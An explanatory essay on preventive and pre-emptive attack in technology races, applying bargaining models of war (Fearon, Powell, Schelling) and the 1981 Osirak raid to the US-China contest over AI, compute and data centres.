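# Preventive attack and first-mover advantage in technology races

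## What is a preventive attack in a technology race?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when the rival is not about to attack. A pre-emptive attack targets a rival that the attacker believes is about to attack. Israel carried out the standard example of each. In June 1967, as Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai desert, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Writers usually call that attack pre-emptive, though some historians dispute the label because they doubt that Egypt had decided to attack. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Writers usually call that raid preventive because Israel feared the reactor might help Iraq make nuclear weapons some years later.

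A government attacks preventively when it sees the balance of power moving against it and would rather fight now than in five years. Pre-emption, by contrast, means striking first in a war that the government believes is days or weeks away. Troop movements and intercepted orders can show that an attack is near, though they sometimes mislead. A preventive attack always rests on a forecast, because no such evidence can show what a rival will be able to do in five years, still less what it will want to do. Officials and analysts often confuse prevention with pre-emption, a complaint made in the foreword to a 2000s monograph by the strategist Colin Gray. The confusion matters because pre-emption causes little of the controversy that prevention does, and international law makes roughly the same distinction.

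A technology race, in which states compete to be first with some powerful technology, makes preventive attacks harder to distinguish from preemptive ones. Suppose a state learns that its rival will finish a system within a month, and that it would have no defence against that system. A strike to stop the rival would still be preventive, however urgent it felt to the people who ordered it, because the rival is about to gain a capability, not to attack.

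A state can also hold a rival back without attacking. Denial means withholding what the rival's programme needs: chips, machines, materials, money or knowledge.

### Having the technology first and striking first

Two kinds of advantage can tempt a state to use force, and a state can have either without the other. First-mover advantage is the lasting benefit of acquiring a technology before rivals do. First-strike advantage is the benefit of attacking before being attacked.

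The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that the wartime project that built the bomb was a race against a German effort that the Americans assumed was under way at the same time. Winning that race gave the United States a fairly short first-mover advantage. It gave little first-strike advantage, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to strike with and the American bombs would have worked much the same after a Soviet attack as before one.

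The 1967 war between Israel and Egypt shows the reverse. Both countries flew jets bought abroad, and neither had a monopoly on any important technology. But parked aircraft are easy targets, so whichever side caught the other's planes on the ground stood to win control of the air in a morning. The benefit came from the timing of the attack, regardless of who had acquired jets first.

The worrying case is a technology that supplies both, so that the first state to get it can also attack without suffering much in return. Whether AI could be such a technology is a separate and much harder question.

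### Three decisions

The leader is the state ahead in the technology and the laggard is the state behind it, regardless of their overall power. For example, a laggard in AI may have a large nuclear arsenal. Together, the two states face three decisions about force.

A leader whose lead is shrinking may attack a rival because it fears being overtaken and expects the rival to then use the technology against it. The attack does not have to stop the rival permanently. A two-year delay may be enough if the leader uses the time well.

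A leader may instead use a temporary lead to disable its rivals permanently, even if none of them is catching up. It attacks because the new technology lets it do something for a while that was impossible before, such as destroying a rival's weapons without retaliation or damaging its research beyond recovery. Merely delaying the rival by two years would be a failure, because the leader would have made an enemy without disabling it.

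A laggard may strike before the leader's lead becomes decisive. Its missiles, spies and hackers are still effective, but it fears they won't be in a year or two. Of the three decisions, this one depends most on guesses about another party's intentions, because the laggard has to judge what the leader would do with a decisive lead it doesn't yet have.

### What an AI programme consists of

An AI programme offers an attacker less obvious targets than a reactor does. Its physical part begins with chips, the specialised processors that do the calculations. Few companies can make the best ones. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), names three companies on which almost everyone depends: ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines; TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer; and Nvidia, the American chip designer.

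Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025 and drawing more than 200 megawatts. The largest planned sites will need several gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear power station. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and a German one about 42. Much of the delay comes from the electricity supply. In North America, large transformers, which convert the voltage of transmission lines to one the site can use, take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five.

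Training an AI model in a data centre produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they would fit on a single ordinary hard drive. Running the model, however, requires at least eight of Nvidia's high-end GB300 processors.

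AI development also depends on researchers and engineers, the training data they collect and the methods they know. Training skilled people takes much longer than building data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that computing power is the ingredient governments can most easily influence, because it is physical, countable and comes from few suppliers. Those qualities presumably also make it the easiest ingredient for an attacker to locate.

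Companies own most of this computing power, and Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Chinese developers have also rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. "China's AI programme" is therefore shorthand for the work of several rival firms, some of it done on machines in third countries, so an attack on the programme could mean an attack on a third country's territory.

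### The means, from mildest to most severe

In order of severity, a state can use denial, covert sabotage, cyberattack, a limited strike or full war.

The United States already uses denial against China. It restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and in 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them to Chinese firms abroad. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has delayed its releases as a result, according to Reuters reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

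Covert sabotage does damage that the victim can't easily trace, for example by supplying faulty parts, bribing an engineer or setting fire to a substation. A cyberattack breaks into the programme's computers to corrupt or erase what is on them. The two overlap, since much hacking is secret. But a cyberattack can be carried out remotely and can reach many sites in one night, which is a reason to rank it higher.

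A limited strike uses aircraft, missiles or drones against a few chosen sites. During the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone hit a data centre belonging to Amazon's cloud business, and Iran's military publicly threatened others, including OpenAI's planned complex in the United Arab Emirates. Because the war was already under way, the strike was not a preventive attack on an AI programme, but it shows that a state at war would treat data centres as targets. In a full war, the most extreme option, the attacker tries to defeat the rival's forces or replace its government so that nobody is left to restart the work.

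The ranking is by violence and risk of retaliation, not by effect. Years without good chips could set a programme back more than the bombing of one building. Denial differs from the rest because it is not an attack, although the government it targets may see little difference.

### Who leads, and by how much

American companies lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's late 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware reports the same figure from Epoch for one pair of models, China's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with a projection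 that the gap could grow to nine months.

The US government's own estimate of the gap is a little larger. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was sceptical, noting that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap.

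Some estimates are smaller, but many of them don't measure the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but these figures compare models by how they are released, not by country. A low figure from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is more relevant because it tracks Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model at the time, which took 93 days to match an earlier frontier score.

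Other comparisons measure the gap in points instead of months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. That is compatible with a lag of half a year, because a small gap in points can take months to close. Rankings also change quickly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, and quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

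The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private tests or undisclosed answers. It reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. By late November, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The US government's testers had likewise found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker in private testing than its developer's report suggested. Public tests may overstate the ability of Chinese models, but the Artificial Analysis result doesn't prove this because the firm changed the subjects of its tests at the same time.

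The best single estimate is probably six to seven months, though anything from three to nine is defensible. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones they have not released.

The United States has a much larger lead in hardware. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power was in the United States in 2025 and 14% was in China. They expect China's production of AI chips in 2026 to reach only 1–2% of the American level. China leads in electricity, having generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024. China has also stayed close partly by learning from, copying or building on American work. ChinaTalk estimates that without that work, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

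Officials in Washington could look at the model scores and power stations and fear that China is half a year behind with room to grow, while officials in Beijing could look at the chip figures and fear that the United States is about to pull away.

### The thresholds that raise the stakes

Half a year might matter a great deal in an AI race if the technology passed certain thresholds in that time, though it would matter little in most industries. Two such thresholds are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at almost all of them. Neither has an agreed test, so companies, governments and researchers can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

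*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. The three decisions about force fit these phases loosely. While both states are still pursuing AGI, fear of being overtaken can push the leader to attack. The laggard's reason to strike is probably most urgent when the leader is on the cusp of AGI. The chance to disable rivals for good, if it came at all, would come while only one state had AGI.

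The scheme assumes that people would know which phase they were in. CNAS concedes that AGI may arrive gradually or out of sight, which would make the phases hard to tell apart. It also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that China is running quite the race Americans imagine, because AGI is a rising priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. A state could therefore attack to win a race to which its rival was not fully committed.

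Even so, CNAS advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Either would be a way for a lagging country to catch up without trying to destroy what the leader has built.

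## Why would a state attack when both sides would do better by bargaining?

War destroys lives, money and property, so for any war there should be some settlement that leaves both sides better off. Wars still happen, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Later theorists have mostly built on his answer.

James Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that in a deal. But any split that gives each player at least $31 is better for both than fighting. Such splits are possible because a deal saves the $40 the players would together spend on fighting.

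Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Let p be the chance that A would win a war, and let cA and cB be the costs of the war to A and B. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Any division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB leaves both better off than fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war. It exists even when one side is much stronger, although the weaker side's share may be small.

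*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that the difficulty of dividing a prize, such as a throne or a holy site, doesn't explain why states fight over it. Both sides would do better to draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, because they would avoid the damage of fighting. They don't because the loser might not honour the draw.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments miss these bargains. One is hidden information. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but governments have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan could not explain how it planned to win without endangering the plan, and Russia would have had no reason to believe mere claims about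 the quality of Japanese forces.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will have later. This problem can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other, and most arguments for preventive attack rely on it.

### How a coming power shift breaks the bargain

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state bargain over a prize that yields 1 in every period, forever. In each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. In a technology race, the rising state may be a laggard that is catching up or a leader about to pull away.

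Both states value a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A prize of 1 per period for ever is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) today. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and with a higher probability, p2, from the next period on. Fighting would cause the declining state a one-off loss of c, which Fearon writes as cB.

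In the second period, after power has shifted, the declining state would get (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c by fighting. The rising state has no reason to offer more than that, so it demands p2 + c(1 − δ) in each period, the most the declining state will accept. The demand includes the cost of war, c, because a state that would lose more by fighting will concede more to avoid it.

In the first period the declining state is still fairly strong, and fighting is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c to it. The most that the rising state can do to prevent an attack is to hand over the whole prize for that one period. It can promise to be generous later, but both sides know that it will have no reason to keep the promise. Peace is therefore worth at most this much to the declining state:

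1 + δ × [(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c]

The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than that. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and cancelling gives Fearon's condition for preventive war:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the coming shift in power, and the right side measures the cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.9, p1 is 0.3 and c is 5, so that a war would cost the declining state half the prize's total value of 10. The right side is then 0.05. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, the left side is 0.15 and the declining state attacks. If the chance will rise only to 0.38, the left side is 0.042 and peace holds.

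Attacking now is worth 7 − 5 = 2 to the declining state. If the rival will reach 0.5, peace is worth only 1, because the declining state gets the whole prize for one period and nothing afterwards. If the rival will reach 0.38, peace can be worth up to 2.08, slightly more than attacking. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, far more than either could expect from a war, and both would agree to it if somebody could enforce it.

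Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Nobody expects the rising state to attack. He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. War can also happen without either side misjudging the other's motives, because a rising state with modest aims may still press its advantage when it has one. The declining state could protect its position by vowing to fight later rather than accept worse terms, but the vow would not be credible, because once the state was weak it would rather give in.

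The inequality stops working when the cost of war, c, is very high, because it assumes that the later demand, p2 + c(1 − δ), is at most 1, and nobody can take more than the whole prize. In the example, a rise to 0.5 brings the demand to 1. A bigger rise could not make peace any worse for the declining state, which would still have the prize for one period. If c were more than 6 instead of 5, attacking would be worth less than that one period, and no power shift would make an attack worthwhile. A state that expects nuclear retaliation faces costs of this kind. But c measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake, so the same damage would mean a smaller c for a government that believed its survival was in question.

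### Why speed matters as well as size

Powell shows that, more generally, bargaining fails when power shifts within a single period by more than the surplus that peace saves. This surplus is the total value of the prize minus the sum of what each side can secure by fighting.

Powell measures the damage from war as a fraction d of the prize. If the states are patient, the declining one fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough. He has the declining state make the offers, so the result doesn't depend on letting the rising state dictate terms.

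The speed of the rise matters because the rising state can make concessions only one period at a time. In the earlier example, a jump from 0.3 to 0.5 led to war. If the same rise is spread evenly over three periods, the rising state can avoid war by leaving its rival 80% of the prize in the first period, 73% in the second and 67% in the third, and keeping all of it after that. Those shares are worth 2 to the declining state today, as much as an attack. When the whole rise comes in one step, the rising state has only one period in which to make concessions, and even the entire prize for that period is worth only 1.

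A period in the model is roughly the time it takes to agree on a payment and deliver it. Arms negotiations often last years, so a technology that changed the balance of power within months could leave no time for instalments.

Sudden jumps cause a similar problem when states are bargaining over a source of power. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In later work, Fearon found that successive concessions don't eventually drive the state making them to fight if each one shifts the balance only slightly, because the states can keep adjusting the deal. The problem arises when one concession changes the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. By Powell's calculation, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war between patient states, the same threshold as before. A deal is therefore possible with a rival whose weapons improve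 a little every year, but may not be with one that is about to become impossible to defend against.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that involves no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to deter it. He thought that if this cost continued indefinitely, it would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A war that removed the threat would end the spending, so risking war can look attractive if deterrence is expensive enough.

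Powell shows that a settlement can also fail because of domestic politics, which the explanations so far have left out by treating each state as a single actor. If victory would improve a government's chances of staying in office, the government may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of the larger total that peace would preserve. Its domestic opponents could in principle compensate it for keeping the peace, but they can't commit to doing so once they hold power.

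### Fear of being struck first

A state may also attack because it fears its rival is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Neither side wants a war, but each suspects the other may strike and knows that the other has the same suspicion.

A game with two choices shows that a state may need only a little fear of its rival to attack. The numbers are the payoffs to the state choosing between the rows, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

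| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 1 |

Both states do best if both wait. But if the rival is going to strike, a state does better to strike too. Let q be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q), and striking is worth 3(1 − q) + q. The two are equal when q is one half, so a state should wait unless it thinks the rival is more likely than not to strike.

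Suppose new weapons make a surprise attack more effective, raising the payoff for striking a rival that waits from 3 to 3.8. Peace is still the best outcome for both, but the limit on q falls to one sixth. If each government sees a 10% chance that the other is bent on war, both will still wait. But if each also sees a 10% chance that an otherwise peaceful rival will strike out of fear, the total chance of attack rises to 19%. That is low enough for both to wait under the original payoffs, but under the new ones both would strike, and each would be right to expect the other to do so.

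Fearon is sceptical of this story. Two governments that both prefer peace to every other outcome can tell each other so, and he finds it far-fetched that they would fail to coordinate. He also notes that Powell argued in 1989 that no such spiral can arise between rational adversaries. But talk may not be enough. With the payoffs above, a state planning to strike would get 3 if its rival waited and only 1 if its rival also struck, so it would promise to wait just as a peaceful state would. A rival would find it more reassuring to see unfuelled bombers, or missiles kept apart from their warheads.

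If striking first is better than peace (a payoff above 4), reassurance fails because a state does best to strike whatever its rival does. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't build trust over many meetings because whoever trusts too soon is killed. In his model, peace cannot be self-enforcing if the advantage of attacking first, measured as the difference between a state's chance of winning when it attacks and when it is attacked, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. For example, if a state would win 70% of the time by attacking and 30% of the time when attacked, the advantage is 0.4, and peace is unstable if the combined costs are less than 40% of the prize.

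Fearon doubts that any real crisis has been this stark. In July 1914, Europe's governments held extreme views of the advantage of striking first, but they had kept the peace until then while holding the same weapons. He thinks the temptation to strike first more often narrows the bargaining range, which makes other disputes more likely to end in war.

Preventive and pre-emptive attacks have a common cause, a shift in power toward the rival. In Powell's analysis, a government that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. This shifts power within hours, rather than over years as in prevention.

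### Attacking on suspicion

The models of preventive war described so far assume that both sides can see the power shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine cases where they can't. They point out that most large, rapid power shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons, not from economic growth. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, writes that growth alone rarely produces shifts that large. This matters because a government can choose not to build a weapon but can hardly choose not to let its economy grow.

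Debs and Monteiro argue that there would be no preventive wars over arms programmes if rivals could immediately see every decision to start a programme. A state would know that starting one would bring an attack, so it wouldn't start. But a state that can hide its programme may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

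A hypothetical example shows how such an attack can be both rational and mistaken. Suppose attacking is worth 2 to the suspicious state whether or not the programme exists, while not attacking is worth 4 if there is no programme and 1 if there is. The state should attack once it thinks the programme is more than two-thirds likely to exist, even though there may be almost a one-in-three chance that there is no programme. If better weapons raise the value of attacking to 3, the threshold falls to one third, and the state could attack even if it thought the programme probably didn't exist.

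Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which American investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme. A state that never attacked on ambiguous evidence would avoid such mistakes, but secret programmes would then be safe from attack, and more states might begin them.

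*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models a state that can work on a bomb for years while another watches through imperfect intelligence. The watching state has good reason to wait while the bomb seems far off, because war takes lives and money and many programmes stall. War becomes more likely when intelligence suggests that the programme is near success. The decision to attack therefore depends heavily on an estimate of progress, which can be too high or too low.

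### Do declining powers start the biggest wars?

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war is typically a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. Rising states have good reason to wait. When there are several great powers, the declining one must be much stronger than any single rival, because it may have to fight them all, but when there are only two, rough equality is enough. Germany in 1914 fits the theory well, since it had perhaps the best army in Europe and its leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

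The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But a list of wars can't show how often declining states attack, because it leaves out the states that declined peacefully.

Fearon doesn't think fear of decline was enough to cause war, even in 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of fighting Russia, partly because they feared its growth, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fear of the future made them more willing to take the risk, and other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about what the other would do, then led to war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up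 heads.

### Deals, doubts and Bismarck

A rising state that expects to be attacked has a strong reason to slow down. In the worked example, it would do better to stop at a 38% chance of winning than to head for 50% and provoke a war. Fearon points out that such a state may even want to give away some of its new strength. He reads the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, as an example of this.

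But a limit on growth is also a promise, so it helps only if the rising state can't break it quickly or in secret. Dismantling a factory is more convincing than pledging to leave it idle. Fearon's example of a deal that couldn't work is a Russian promise before 1914 to go easy on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. Russia might have meant it, but once it was stronger, nothing would have made it keep the promise. Limits in a technology race have a similar problem, because a state that scraps its machines still knows how to build them.

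Doubt about the forecast can prevent war even without a deal. In the earlier example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 that is certain to happen leads to war. If the rise might not happen, the declining state has a chance of keeping its present bargaining strength, which would be worth 2 to it in later periods, compared with nothing if the rise happens. It then does better by attacking only if the rise is more than about 44% likely. Forecasts of this kind usually depend on several developments that favour the rival, and three steps that are each 70% likely have only a 34% chance of all happening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about advanced AI, where a rival of the United States may doubt that lasting dominance is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other states' survival.

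In *Are You Certain?*, Schub finds that leaders and their advisers often treat their estimates as more precise than the information allows. This error is most common when the officials in charge of diplomacy have no part in making the estimates, or when the leader has no combat experience. According to Schub, such unjustified certainty can make war more likely, even though justified certainty about an opponent makes it less likely.

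An attacker also has to forecast what the attack will achieve. In Fearon's model the winner takes everything permanently, which fits a war of conquest better than an air raid. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing models of the commitment problem don't explain why peace returns, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey thought a theory of war should also do. After a limited strike, the rival still exists, is probably angrier, and is free to begin again. The attacker loses less than it would in a full war, but may face the same choice a few years later.

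Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor from 1871 to 1890, rejected preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that nobody can see far enough into the plans of Providence to act on them in advance, and he is said to have compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death. In the model's terms, he didn't believe that anyone could know p2, so better arithmetic would not have answered his objection. When senior German generals pressed for a war against Russia in 1887, he refused. Their forecast was partly right, since Germany did end up fighting Russia and France together, but that war came 27 years later and Russia collapsed first.

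## What did the attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria achieve?

A limited strike leaves the rival free to begin again, so at best the attacker gains time. The strike's value is the delay it causes, minus any acceleration of the rival's program it provokes and the harm from retaliation and diplomatic damage.

If a strike makes a government speed up its weapons programme, the faster pace can easily cancel the delay. Suppose a government needs ten more years to build a bomb, and a strike destroys three years' worth of work. At its old pace it will now need 13 years. If the strike alarms it into doubling that pace, it will need only six and a half, so the strike will have brought the bomb closer. In this example the strike backfires if the pace rises by more than 30%, because the three years of work destroyed equal 30% of the ten that remained. A drifting programme is an especially poor target,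 because it might never have produced a bomb, which leaves little to delay, and an attack may give it the purpose it lacked.

The test also requires guessing what the rival would have done without an attack. Most of the dispute over Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq is about that guess.

### What Israel bombed in 1981

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons in about 1971 because it feared Israel's. A few years later it asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, can serve as the explosive core of a bomb. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller one. The pair became known as Osirak, or Osiraq. According to political scientist Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Saddam Hussein,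 then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

Before bombing the Osirak reactor, Israel pressed France to stop helping Iraq build it. In April 1979, Israeli agents bombed a French plant near Toulon, damaging the reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq. They may also have murdered engineers working for Iraq. *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (Shafaq News, 2021), a republished National Security Archive briefing, says that the American ambassador to Israel, Sam Lewis, warned Washington in July 1980 that Prime Minister Menachem Begin might order an attack. Iranian aircraft bombed the site that autumn, soon after the Iran-Iraq war began, but did little damage.

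Israel had good evidence that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons but much poorer evidence of how soon he could get them. Estimates at the time ranged from one or two years to as many as ten, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*. France had told the United States about secret technical measures to make the reactor and its fuel harder to misuse, such as irradiating the fuel before delivery, but it is unclear whether anyone told Israel. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the American documents are strong evidence that the Europeans had already contained Iraq's ambitions. If so, Israel may have attacked without knowing about measures that made the attack less necessary.

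On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, but no Israelis. But Iraq kept about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that France had sent as fuel in 1980. It also salvaged pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck, which it planned to reuse in a secret reactor.

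### Could the reactor have supplied a bomb?

Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made differ widely. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and using that little requires a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build. The table lists annual estimates that Reiter collected and how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kilograms at each rate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
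|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of them. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely need ten to 30 years to build a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. At the other extreme, the analyst Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the raid in 2004, assumed 25 kilograms a year, which Reiter considers far too high.

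All these figures assume that Iraq could have made plutonium without being stopped. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to visit as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods, each about a metre long, in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied. France was planning to switch to Caramel, a fuel enriched to about 7% instead of 93%, which could not be used in a bomb and was poorly suited to making plutonium.

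Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that inspections would have failed. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for some months after the Iranian bombing, claiming the building was unsafe, and it could have blinded cameras by declaring a wartime blackout. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case against quick, secret production is convincing, but it is weaker for the longer term because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989. After that, much would have depended on France's willingness to cut off the fuel.

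The reactor was probably meant for training. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, cites evidence that Iraq wanted to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a better reactor that nobody inspected. The physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the ruins in 1982, went further and told the Institute for Public Accuracy that Iraq's programme before 1981 was peaceful. That is hard to reconcile with what Saddam had said in public, though Wilson's claim that the reactor was unsuited to making bombs is better supported.

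### What Iraq did next

Within months of the raid, Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had detained since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had renounced nuclear weapons. Inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

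Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Writers on the raid often repeat these figures, which are less reliable than they appear. They come from two Iraqi scientists, Jafar and Khidhir Hamza. Saddam's defector son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, called Hamza a professional liar. It is also unclear whether the dollar figures are annual budgets or totals. But several other accounts agree that Saddam's commitment grew after the raid.

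In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that the attack had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also to take a harder and slower technical route. She gives more weight to the first effect, and described Iraq's effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife).

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter both doubt that the raid on Iraq's reactor succeeded, but they disagree about whether Iraq already had a weapons programme. In Reiter's account, Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, so the raid enlarged an existing project. Braut-Hegghammer's version seems safer because Reiter's source for that order is Hamza's memoir. They may partly be defining a programme differently, since a leader can demand a bomb years before anyone organises the work to make one.

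The slower route was uranium enrichment, raising the share of the type of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Iraq tried several methods and eventually concentrated on centrifuges, machines that separate the types by spinning uranium gas at high speed. For years it made little progress. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who spent their days in meetings blaming one another. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. Progress sped up only after Saddam put Kamil in charge and Kamil began buying equipment in Germany and elsewhere.

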